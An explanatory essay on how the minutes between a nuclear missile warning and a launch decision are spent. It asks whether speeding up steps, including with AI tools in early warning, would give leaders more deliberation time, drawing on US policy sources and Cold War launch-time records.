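# Whether faster steps in nuclear warning and launch give leaders more or less time to decide

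## How the minutes between warning and a launch decision are spent

Nuclear command and control is the system through which a state's leaders learn of a possible attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union designed theirs around a large missile attack that would arrive about half an hour after launch. In that half hour, sensors have to detect the missiles, officers have to judge whether the warning is genuine, and someone has to reach the leader, who may want to fire back before the incoming warheads land. The leader has only the remaining time to decide. Can speeding up the other steps give the leader more time, or does it end up leaving less?

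One argument is that if analysts can interpret a signal a minute faster, the leader has a minute more to decide. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the country's long-range nuclear forces, told senators that his command would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate decision-making" (quoted in Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The opposing argument is that a rival who fears a first strike will see only a faster launch and speed up in turn, eliminating the extra minute. That would damage crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Judging between the two arguments requires knowing how the minutes are spent now.

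The *warning window* is the time from the first detectable sign of an attack to the arrival of the weapons that would destroy the forces or leaders at stake. Much of it goes on *sub-decisions*, meaning any step in warning or launch other than the leader's own choice, such as classifying a signal or sending an order. Add the physical business of getting missiles out of the ground, and the total is the *processing time*. The *deliberation time* is the remainder, in which the leader can think, consult and decide:

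deliberation time = warning window − processing time

The subtraction applies only to a leader who wants to keep the option of *launch under attack*, which means firing missiles after warning of an attack but before it destroys them. (Many writers call this launch on warning.) The *launch deadline* is the last moment at which an order can still get the threatened missiles away. The alternative to launch under attack is *ride-out*, in which the state absorbs the attack and its leader then decides on retaliation with the forces that survive. Ride-out depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear first strike. A leader who has that capability, and trusts it, can let the deadline pass. Nuclear decisions may therefore take very different lengths of time, which Shanahan puts at minutes in launch-on-warning scenarios and days or weeks in others.

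### From the first signal to the launch

The American sequence from warning to launch runs through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the Pentagon's term for the sensors, procedures, people and links that warn leaders and carry their orders. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that NC3 comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

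The first sign of an attack is the heat of a rocket motor, which American infrared satellites can detect and report while the missile is still climbing. Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then look for the same missile. A ground radar cannot detect anything below the horizon, so its report comes later than the satellite's, and faster computing cannot shorten the wait for the missile to rise into view. The United States accepts this delay because of a rule called *dual phenomenology*, which requires two independent sensors working on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a signal before officers treat it as a viable threat. The reasoning is that whatever deceives a heat sensor is unlikely to deceive a radar at the same moment.

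Human analysts next estimate the scope of the attack and ask whether the warning makes sense given the international situation, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required. They are there partly to check the machines, which they can do only if they resist *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, early-warning crews have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to give a preliminary assessment of whether North America is under nuclear missile attack. They get plenty of practice, because a rocket launch somewhere in the world needs their attention every day.

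If the threat still appears real after these checks, officers convene a conference over secure links. Advisers normally hold a lower-level conference among themselves before anyone brings in the president, and they can end the process there if the warning turns out to be false. A military aide helps the president join and carries the "football", a satchel that holds the war plans and a single page showing the main options. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on those options and their consequences. The secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are also supposed to be on the line. Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time and sometimes none of them checked in, so the president may be consulting only the head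 of Strategic Command.

The choice belongs to the president alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper reserving the decision to the president. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 memorandum in which General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the "chain of command". The defense secretary does not confirm the order either, contrary to a common belief. The president may ask for an option that is not in the book, but Blair estimated that a new option could take hours or days to execute, while a prepared one takes minutes. A president facing a deadline can therefore realistically only choose a prepared option or wait.

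A president who decides to fire proves his or her identity by reading out a code from a card, the "biscuit", which takes a few seconds. Staff in the Pentagon's war room have listened to the conference and already begun drafting the launch order. They then take a couple of minutes to format it and transmit it straight to the firing crews. The order is shorter than a tweet. It names the war plan and the time to begin, and it carries a code that unlocks the weapons and another that the crews compare with one in their safe. In the underground control centers for the Minuteman missiles, the crews can finish their checklist in little more than a minute. On Blair's account, as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gave the order. The missiles still need a little time to get clear of the area before the attacking warheads explode over it.

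Chambers and colleagues think this picture of a fast track from signal to launch misrepresents the process. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, and a launch is one possible outcome, not the default. Blair, by contrast, described the reaction to an apparent attack as "a rote enactment of a prepared script". The two accounts are largely compatible, because Chambers and colleagues are describing all nuclear crises, most of which allow hours or days, while Blair was writing about the one case with a launch deadline, which leaves little room for going back and forth.

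### Why silos and leaders set the deadline

According to Chambers and colleagues, a president faces a deadline of minutes only when part of the force is under threat, cannot be moved to safety, and can still be fired before the attack destroys it. Missiles in silos meet all three conditions. Their positions are fixed, the warning system can detect the attack as it approaches, and the command system can launch them in time.

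Submarines on patrol do not face the same pressure to launch quickly as silo-based missiles. An adversary has no credible way of finding them at present, and a submarine that comes under threat can act to protect itself. Submarines need roughly 15 minutes to respond to the president's order, longer than silo crews, but the delay matters very little because they are not about to be destroyed. Bombers are more exposed at their bases, but with enough warning they can fly away without attacking anyone. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and Blair put the time to load them at 12 to 24 hours, too long for a response that must begin within minutes.

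Even for the silos, the pressure to act quickly depends on the size of the attack. If a few warheads were heading for a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would survive, and a president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure becomes severe only in a massive *counterforce* strike (an attack on the other side's nuclear forces or their command system) that looks likely to succeed. This case sets the pace of the whole warning and launch process, although Chambers and colleagues considered it the least likely of the circumstances in which a president might need to act promptly. In 2019 they thought Russia was the only potential adversary with enough weapons to contemplate such a strike.

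Danger to the leadership also creates haste. A president who expects to die or lose contact with the forces within minutes may feel pushed to give the order while it can still get through, even if the submarines are safe. There may also be much less warning than for an attack on the silos. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, and Chambers and colleagues worried most about cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders (maneuvering weapons that fly at very high speed), since existing radars and satellites are poorly placed to track either. Extra warning gives the president a better chance of leaving the target area alive, and a president who expects to survive has less reason to launch early. Plans for succession and evacuation, and a "thin line" of communications that should keep working through a nuclear attack, serve the same purpose.

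### How many minutes remain

Published estimates of missile flight times agree fairly well. Blair gave 30 minutes for a missile from the other side of the planet and 15 for one from a forward-deployed submarine. The Congressional Research Service gives similar figures, and Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, gives roughly 30 minutes for a missile from Russia. Estimates of how much of that time the president has to decide are much less precise. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, after which the president has six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow less than 10 minutes. Dumbacher writes of "only a few moments", and Chambers and colleagues, whose public text has a classified annex, say only "a limited number of minutes".

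The made-up time budget below helps show what drives these numbers. Its allotments are round figures, not measurements. It assumes a 30-minute flight, steps taken one at a time, and a president who wants to be able to launch the silo missiles before impact.

| Step | Illustrative minutes | Clock at the end | Published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | |
| Confirmation and assessment | 4 | 6 | 3 minutes for a preliminary assessment (Blair) |
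| Convening and briefing | 4 | 10 | Briefing as short as 30 seconds (Blair) |
| Deliberation | 12 | 22 | 6 or less (Blair); under 10, including time to absorb the information (Congressional Research Service) |
| Sending the order | 4 | 26 | A couple of minutes (Blair) |
| Launch and escape | 4 | 30 | Little more than a minute for the crews' checklist (Blair) |

Processing takes 18 minutes, which leaves the president 12 minutes to decide, from minute 10 to the launch deadline at minute 22. This is twice what Blair allowed and more than the 10 minutes that the Congressional Research Service reports as a ceiling. The difference from the ceiling is larger than these figures suggest, because the ceiling includes the time the president spends taking in the information. Counted that way, the president in this example has up to 16 minutes.

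Much of the disagreement comes from authors assuming different missiles. The table allows 2 minutes for detection, and Blair allows 3 for assessment, half a minute for the briefing, and 5 from the order to the last launch. Under this same procedure, a 30-minute flight leaves 19½ minutes to decide, while a 15-minute flight, as in a submarine attack, leaves 4½. Allowing 2 minutes to get people on the line reduces these figures to 17½ and 2½. Blair's "six minutes or less" is therefore close to the figures for the submarine attack. The illustrative budget leaves no time to decide in that attack, because its 18 minutes of processing exceed the flight time by 3. Under the same budget, shortening the flight from 30 minutes to 25 reduces deliberation from 12 minutes to 7.

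But some steps overlap, so adding up their times overstates the total processing time, though it is hard to tell from public sources by how much. The war room starts drafting before the president has chosen. Strategic Command, according to Blair, tries to activate the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground.

There is also some doubt whether the six minutes is a remainder in the formula's sense. Blair presented it as the time within which officers press a president to decide, a practice known as "jamming" that he said was still the norm in nuclear exercises. Staff anxious not to miss the physical deadline presumably set an earlier one of their own. In that case a faster radar or message would not change the six minutes until somebody rewrote the procedure. Blair campaigned to abolish both silo missiles and launch on warning, so he had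 a motive for dwelling on the shortest case. But his timings for the mechanical steps are short, which implies more time for the president, and that is not the conclusion he was arguing for. It seems reasonable to trust the timings as orders of magnitude and to treat the six minutes as a description of one bad case.

### The option to wait

The American government holds that its president never has to meet the launch deadline. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the country can launch its forces during a nuclear attack but does not depend on doing so for a credible response. President Biden's guidance directed the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. It also kept the silo missiles on day-to-day alert, which allows a prompt launch, and some of the submarines at sea, which allows the country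 to do without one. Chambers and colleagues trace the policy of not relying on launch under attack across several administrations, and they insist that a president can always choose not to fire and to gather more information.

They accept that a president who waits may, in some circumstances, leave the country in a worse position. They also argue that an adversary who knows the missiles might be launched within minutes has less reason to think a disarming strike could work. Because of this deterrent effect, they recommend keeping the option of a prompt launch while making its use less necessary.

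Critics doubt that the policy would hold during an actual warning. Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who recalled that policy assumed the United States would accept the first wave of an attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". According to Butler, the military built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. His account concerns what a president would hear from the people on the line, so it does not refute the official position that the forces can retaliate after an attack, which is true. Butler was also describing the Cold War, and Chambers and colleagues report that those who run the conferences have since made the scripts more conversational and trained for a wider set of scenarios. No one knows whether these changes would relieve the pressure on a president during a real warning.

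The position may change. In 2026 the Pentagon began a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Calea Europeană reported in *Pentagon* that Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, said he expected no radical changes.

Much less is public about Russia and China. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes, but it is unclear whether a launch requires all three. Saltini and colleagues, however, describe the Russian system, like the American one, as serving a single decision-maker. If a Russian launch does require several people, it must also take time to reach them and get their agreement, a step the American process does not have.

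China has a simpler command system than either, with no decades-old equipment to work around, and Saltini and colleagues think this lets it adopt new technology more quickly. Its declared policy is no first use of nuclear weapons, though Dumbacher notes that it is also expanding its arsenal, which will likely reach 1,000 weapons by 2030. The policy allows either ride-out or launch under attack, because it doesn't specify whether China would wait for the first explosion before retaliating. China appears to be moving towards a force that would not have to wait.

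## Calculating how much deliberation time a faster step adds

The case for automation begins with the fact that an attacker's missiles take the same time to arrive whatever software the defender has. If the warning window is fixed and processing time shrinks, deliberation time has to grow by exactly as much:

minutes added to deliberation = minutes removed from processing

The arithmetic is sound, but a tool can do its own job in a tenth of the time without shortening the total processing time.

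In January 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Sarah Mineiro, a space and defense specialist, argued that it should. According to the transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), she put the time between an intercontinental missile's appearance and the need for a response at around 25 to 30 minutes, "with very little flex". She argued that machines should use that time for what they do best, which is processing sensor data, classifying what the sensors have detected and calculating flight paths, so that the human has more time to think about the consequences of firing back. She called this expanding the "decision space". She would allow AI across almost the whole system but would not let it release weapons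 on its own authority.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, had already claimed that automation, if properly used, could "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". They expected it to help by handling incoming information quickly and by conveying a leader's orders. But they were writing mostly about older software that follows if-then rules, such as an airliner's autopilot. They thought machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. That makes it less surprising that Scharre spoke against Mineiro in 2025, when he called buying time an "admirable goal" but doubted that leaders could trust the software's output.

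Some arms control specialists accept the argument on conditions. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by the London institute Chatham House, thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, but only if it does not raise false alarms. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also expects more time if governments apply the tools correctly. Higgins adds that AI should support the decision process "but not necessarily speed it up". Some part of the process must go faster to free any time. Higgins's two claims are consistent if the sub-decisions go faster and the leader's own choice does not.

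### Starting earlier or finishing later

Faster detection, assessment or briefing lets deliberation start earlier, while faster transmission or launch lets it end later. In the illustrative budget for a 30-minute flight, the president can deliberate from minute 10 to minute 22. Cutting 4 minutes from the early steps would let deliberation start at minute 6, and cutting them from the late steps instead would let it run until minute 26. Either change gives the president 16 minutes instead of 12, so cutting the 18 minutes of processing by less than a quarter adds a third to deliberation time.

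The same saving makes a bigger proportional difference when the flight is shorter:

| Warning window (minutes) | Deliberation with 18 minutes of processing | Deliberation with 14 minutes of processing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 16 |
| 25 | 7 | 11 |
| 15 | None (3 minutes short) | 1 |

The 5-minute difference between the ends of Mineiro's range of 25 to 30 minutes matters more to the president than the 4 minutes saved.

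In the 15-minute submarine attack, the launch deadline falls at minute 7 and the briefing ends at minute 10, three minutes too late to save the silo missiles. Saving 4 minutes turns that shortfall into one minute of deliberation. The president then has a minute to decide whether to fire those missiles, whereas the slower system would have left only the submarines and whatever else survived. Anyone who fears a hasty launch more than the loss of the silos might reasonably prefer the slower system.

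The sum does not capture every difference between an earlier start and a later deadline. An earlier start leaves more time to get advisers on the line or to leave the target area, which helps even a president who does not intend to fire before impact, whereas a later deadline helps only with launch under attack. But a later deadline adds minutes when the sensors have followed the missiles for longer and the analysts know more, and it does not require anyone to hurry a check on the warning. It makes no difference to the decision if officers keep pressing for an answer by the old deadline.

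### Steps that hold nothing up

Adding up the time saved at each step works only if each step waits for the one before. When steps overlap, a faster step shortens the whole process only if it is on the *critical path*, the chain of steps that determines how soon the process can finish.

Suppose the satellites report at minute 2. Officers immediately begin calling advisers, which takes 5 minutes, while analysts take 4 minutes to assess the warning. The briefing cannot begin until both groups have finished, at minute 7. If software cuts the assessment from 4 minutes to 1, the president gains no time, because the advisers still are not all on the line until minute 7. Cutting only the calls, from 5 minutes to 3, gains the president 1 minute, because the analysts finish at minute 6. Making both changes shortens the two steps by a total of 5 minutes but starts the briefing only 2 minutes earlier,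 at minute 5.

When dual phenomenology relies on radar for confirmation, analysts must wait for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon, and software can't shorten that wait. Suppose the missile comes into view at minute 5 of the illustrative budget, and analysts then need one minute to match the radar track with the satellite report. Software can save at most one of the 4 minutes allotted to confirmation and assessment.

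The Missile Defense Agency, which develops missile defenses for the Pentagon, was looking for better software to identify what its sensors pick up, including an upgrade for the early warning radars, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (2025). Such software could shorten the minute after the missile appears, but not the wait before it appears. Shortening that wait would require a different second sensor that could detect the missile sooner, or a weaker rule about confirmation.

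Published timings also suggest a rough upper limit on the time gained. On Blair's figures, the preliminary assessment and the sending of the launch order take about five minutes together. If software did both instantly and nothing else held up the process, the president would gain those five minutes. Saving four minutes would mean eliminating most of the work in the two steps, and a claim of ten minutes would need a very good explanation.

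In a 2019 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Chambers and colleagues also doubted that the gains would be large. They wrote that missile flight time limits the time to decide in a large-scale attack, and that "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They thought extra warning would be most useful against an attempt to kill the national leadership. Otherwise they saw limited value in it for relieving time pressure, and suggested that the government could give priority to reducing false alarms.

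Their "only" may be too dismissive for the attacks that arrive fastest. On Blair's timings, a submarine attack leaves 2½ minutes after allowing two to get people on the line, so one more minute is a large addition. Their judgment looks right for a large attack from the other side of the planet, where a minute adds little to 12.

Chambers and colleagues saw more promise in detecting an attack before any missile is launched. Analysts might notice unusual movements of nuclear forces, or intercept an adversary's deliberations or orders. This lengthens the warning window rather than speeding up processing, so missile flight time no longer limits the gain. During the Cold War, American analysts tracked the routine behavior of Soviet forces closely enough to recognize departures from it, but this capability has since weakened. Chambers and colleagues recommended rebuilding it. They acknowledged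 that officials might read too much into what they see, but considered this risk manageable because early signs would prompt planning and discussion, not a launch.

AI may also come to be used in this work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, drawing on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, describes its growing use in systems that predict launches. The article warns that such predictions will encourage attacks on missiles still on the ground. The earlier warning would then be used to strike first rather than to give a president longer to consider retaliation.

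### When assessment and choice alternate

The subtraction treats assessment as finished when deliberation begins. Chambers and colleagues describe a back-and-forth in which assessment continues during deliberation, because a better understanding of the attack changes which responses make sense. A president might ask where the missiles are heading, rule out an option based on the answer, and then ask something else. All this happens within the 12 minutes, so some of the time budgeted for deliberation is spent waiting for more processing.

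Speed can then help without adding any time. Suppose each question takes two minutes to answer and two to discuss, so a president with twelve minutes can work through three questions. If each answer takes one minute instead, the president can work through four in the same time, which gives one more chance to discover a mistake. Chambers and colleagues treat making better use of the available time as a separate aim from increasing it. Anyone who claims that a system "buys time" ought to specify which of the two they mean.

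A launch deadline leaves little time for such rounds, so the subtraction is still a tolerable approximation in the half-hour case and a better one in the 15-minute case.

A better tool for briefing the president might both save time and improve how it is used. Chambers and colleagues reported that in the most urgent cases the president would probably learn about the attack by voice or video conference, without the visual aids available for other emergencies, such as models of a hurricane's path. In 2019 the Air Force was leading work on a display to provide them. Chambers and colleagues expected that a president who could see the situation would understand it sooner and have more time left to decide. The display would have to work in every situation, draw on reliable data and keep up with events. It would also have to be simple enough for the president to use, which is not easy to achieve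 while showing a complicated attack accurately.

General Cotton wanted help preparing the options. In a November 2024 talk, quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he imagined a president telling him what the president wanted done. Cotton said he would much rather come back with some options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". That might save a lot of time in a slow crisis. It would add nothing to the 12 minutes in the illustrative budget, because a president facing a launch deadline would not be waiting for a new plan. It might, however, give the president an additional option within those 12 minutes, provided that the crews could also carry it out in time. Cotton was describing what he would like to have, and he gave no test result.

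### What machines already do and what officials want next

Early warning already relies heavily on machines. Mineiro said AI is used in image and signal processing, in the analysis of data from missile-warning sensors, and in the systems that combine warnings into an assessment of an attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, more cautiously describes early-warning systems as "semi-automated": they detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as AI, which Mineiro acknowledged people define in many ways. Under either description, today's timings already include whatever time these systems save. A new tool has to save time beyond that, and people spend much of the remaining time checking, calling and briefing one another.

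Several plans concern the early steps. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. In a real attack, this would save time only if operators would otherwise have been busy with false tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for new technology, has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes possible uses, such as comparing the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures or spotting a faulty sensor. These could make a warning easier to believe or dismiss. It is less clear that they would make the assessment faster, because analysts may need time to examine a connection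 they would not have found themselves.

For the late steps, the Air Force wants help sending orders. Major General Ty Neuman told a 2025 symposium that speed was "probably the most critical thing" in the next generation of NC3. He was then head of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo missiles. He imagined AI choosing the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He argued that a human operator could not work out which path was safe when signals were going in a hundred directions and some were compromised.

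This might save very little time in peacetime, when sending the order takes only a couple of minutes. It would save more in a war that had already damaged satellites and communication links, because the same step might then take much longer. In that case the software would prevent a loss of time rather than add to what the president has today. This distinction matters for the whole time budget, because Chambers and colleagues expected the warning sensors to work at reduced capacity in the kind of conflict that might lead Russia to attempt a disarming strike. A tool that kept processing at 18 minutes under those conditions could be valuable, even though a peacetime test would show no improvement.

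Officials often give resilience as the reason for adopting AI. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Cotton said in October 2024 that NC3 had to become more resilient to adversaries, including by adopting AI and machine learning. Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) also links the two, and predicts that moving from analog to digital systems will bring more speed and resilience but also new weaknesses to cyberattack. Other proposed uses are less directly related to the president's decision time. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to analyze cyber threats, which might prevent a failure when the system is needed but would not shorten any step.

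Officials also speak of "decision advantage". Admiral Richard Correll, who succeeded Cotton at Strategic Command, described using "data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. Cotton had used the same phrase about AI and data analysis. Decision advantage is relative to an opponent, and a commander can gain it by deciding sooner. Mineiro's "decision space" is the leader's own time to think, and a commander who decides sooner may leave some of it unused. The same software could serve either purpose, so officials who promise decision advantage are not necessarily promising the president more time.

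In more recent remarks opening Strategic Command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll spoke of "integrating artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" as well as modernizing NC3, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He listed them as separate parts of a wider modernization effort and did not say that AI would shorten a particular step in warning or launch.

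The Pentagon may be doing less to put AI into nuclear operations than the speeches suggest. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this work was "clearly taking a back seat" there. Work continued on the cybersecurity of NC3, among other things, but the department was concentrating on using AI for intelligence analysis, military planning and operations, and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Agahi writes that AI significantly reduced the time needed to find targets in that war, and cites the campaign as a warning about relying on unverified assessments. Finding targets for conventional strikes is a different task from confirming a missile attack, so time saved on the first is little evidence of time saved on the second.

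None of these officials or writers gives a measured saving in minutes for any step between a nuclear warning and a launch. Cotton's comparison of hours with minutes is the most specific, but it expresses a hope. Measuring the saving would require exercises in which crews and advisers went through the same simulated attack with and without the new tool. Observers would record when the president's briefing ended and the last moment at which an order could still get the missiles away. The tool adds deliberation time only if the interval between those two times is longer with it. Timing the software alone would miss other delays, such as waiting for advisers to join the call or for the missile to come into the radar's view.

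## What earlier gains in launch speed did to decision time

Without such exercises, the best evidence comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers cut the time between an order and a launch from hours to minutes. The effects of those cuts are hard to isolate because warning systems, arsenals and politics changed at the same time. But officials on both sides left records or later gave testimony about what they expected the extra speed to do.

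### Bombers that could turn back

In the 1950s the United States relied for retaliation mainly on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC). Analysts at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, described the American strike force as soft and relatively few targets. They thought an attack on it would be hard to recognize in time, even with better sensors and a quicker reaction. The Air Force chief of staff raised the same weakness with the Joint Chiefs in 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. He complained of marginal early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert. His answer was Fail Safe, a procedure in which the bombers would take off quickly but go on to their targets only if specifically instructed to.

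Strategic Air Command (SAC) constantly practiced sending its bombers out on alert. Crews never knew when they set out whether the alert was real or a test, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. Under the "fail-safe" procedure the article describes, each crew needed a coded order to continue past a set point on its route, and could arm its weapons only beyond that point. A bomber that lost radio contact would not attack. The name came from the engineering principle that a device should do little or no harm when it fails, as when a train stops because its driver has collapsed and released the pedal.

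Faster take-off let the president postpone the decision to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bombers must be in the air within 10 minutes of a warning, and that after three hours' flight they turn back unless ordered to attack. If take-off committed them to attack, the president would have 10 minutes to choose between attacking and perhaps losing the bombers. Under Fail Safe, the president has three hours and ten minutes, and will know long before then whether any missiles have landed.

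Officials at the time understood that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled after launch. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, describes a study by the National Security Council's planning board from the years when Washington feared a Soviet lead in missiles. The board considered commanders' ability to recall bombers an important advantage. It doubted that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. President Reagan's nuclear directive, NSDD 13, later kept the same distinction. It required the country to be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning of a Soviet attack, but ruled out relying on launch-on-warning in an "irrevocable manner".

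These documents are good evidence of what Fail Safe was for, but not of how a president would have used the extra hours, since no real attack came. The procedure also had drawbacks. SAC sent crews up during the 1956 Suez crisis so that Soviet radars would pick them up, and an opponent watching such a flight could not be sure that the bombers would turn back. By 1959 Canadian officials were growing anxious about nuclear-armed bombers crossing their territory, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*. A president surprised by an attack today could not send up bombers and recall them later, because they no longer stand ready with nuclear weapons on board.

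### Missiles that could leave within minutes

Launching a ballistic missile faster speeds up an irreversible step, because nobody can call the missile back. The first intercontinental missiles were slow to launch because crews had to load liquid fuel shortly before firing. The American Minuteman used solid fuel and could stand ready for years. In the fall of 1962, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that once the first Minuteman complex was on normal alert, all 20 of its missiles could launch in 30 seconds.

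The best testimony on the Soviet side comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with former Soviet officials conducted around the end of the Soviet Union (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). The two officials who gave launch times were General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, and General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

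The table lists their figures beside American ones and shows the latest time an order could be given if the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive.

| Missiles | Time from order to launch | Latest moment for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles of the 1960s, including fueling and attaching warheads | 5 to 6 hours (Danilevich) | 4½ to 5½ hours before the attacker launches |
| An early Soviet missile | 20 minutes (Korobushin) | Minute 10 |
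| Minuteman, on a slow official schedule | 15 minutes (McDonnell Douglas) | Minute 15 |
| Minuteman, including the climb to high altitude | About 7 minutes (RAND, 1975) | Minute 23 |
| Soviet silo missiles from the mid-1970s | 73 seconds (Korobushin) | Just before minute 29 |

The figures do not all measure the same thing, and only RAND's includes time for the missile to escape. The third row is surprising for a missile that could launch within 30 seconds. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed 4 minutes to decode and transmit the order and 11 for the launch crews. The Air Force had set the 11 minutes so that no crew would launch before all the others had finished their preparations. Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told the National Security Archive that by his time the crews needed 3 minutes at most. If he is right, changing the procedure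 saved at least 8 minutes that the faster missile had not saved by itself.

Launch under attack did not follow automatically either. A witness recalled Robert McNamara telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if that required 10,000 Minutemen. In 1968 SAC's planners thought launching on warning was the best military response if the Soviets tried to trap the missiles in their silos with explosions overhead. But they called it "politically unacceptable" and expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved. Infrared satellites came into service in the early 1970s, and Blair remembered practicing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. A launch-under-attack option for the Minuteman force entered the war plan on October 1, 1979, seventeen years after Zuckert's letter.

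Launch on warning did not strictly require Minuteman. McNamara had told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to launch every bomber on alert, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. Minuteman made it possible to launch a planned thousand missiles on warning, rather than a small force. As Soviet missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, officials worried that those thousand might not survive an attack, which gave them a reason to want the missiles launched before they could be hit. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, saw alternatives, such as abandoning land-based missiles and relying entirely on submarines. He thought launch-on-warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but conceded that Washington might be forced into it.

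By the formula, the fast missiles added deliberation time. A president whose missiles needed hours to prepare had no time to choose launch under attack. Around 1970, by contrast, a naval officer, Commander James Martin, told a government advisory committee that there would be "about 20 minutes in there" for the decision. But the earlier president had not faced a deadline of minutes for saving his missiles, because he could only have ridden out the attack and used whatever survived. In 1978, Pentagon analysts reviewing launch under attack as a way to protect the Minutemen wrote that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They added that if communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass very quickly to a successor who already understood the warning system.

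Fast missiles were no help if the command system could not keep up. A 1981 Pentagon report considered a Soviet submarine attack while American forces were on high alert. Attacks on the command system would begin only 3.5 minutes after the first missile emerged from the water. No combination of systems and procedures would allow enough time to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

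### The Soviet case for faster missiles

Danilevich argued that faster launch gave Soviet leaders more time to decide. When missiles took hours to prepare, he said, Soviet strategy was to pre-empt, because "you cannot have a retaliatory strike" if preparation starts only after the enemy's attack. Missiles with sealed fuel tanks, which could be ready in a minute or two, arrived around 1970 and made retaliation possible. With readiness in seconds and modern early warning, he said, "a whole quorum of decision makers can be gathered together", where once they might have had only a minute or two to decide.

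Korobushin's figures support him, as Hines and colleagues recorded them. Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat it as confirmed until radar had established the missiles' paths, about 14 minutes before impact. An order then took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to all the launch sites, and the missiles took 60 seconds to fire:

14 minutes − 13 seconds − 60 seconds = 12 minutes 47 seconds

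That is close to Korobushin's statement that the leadership could take more than 10 minutes and still retaliate in time. A missile that needed 20 minutes to launch would have required an order at least 6 minutes before the radar could confirm an attack. The faster missiles therefore let Soviet leaders wait for the second sensor. This is the best example in the Cold War record of faster launch giving leaders time to check a warning.

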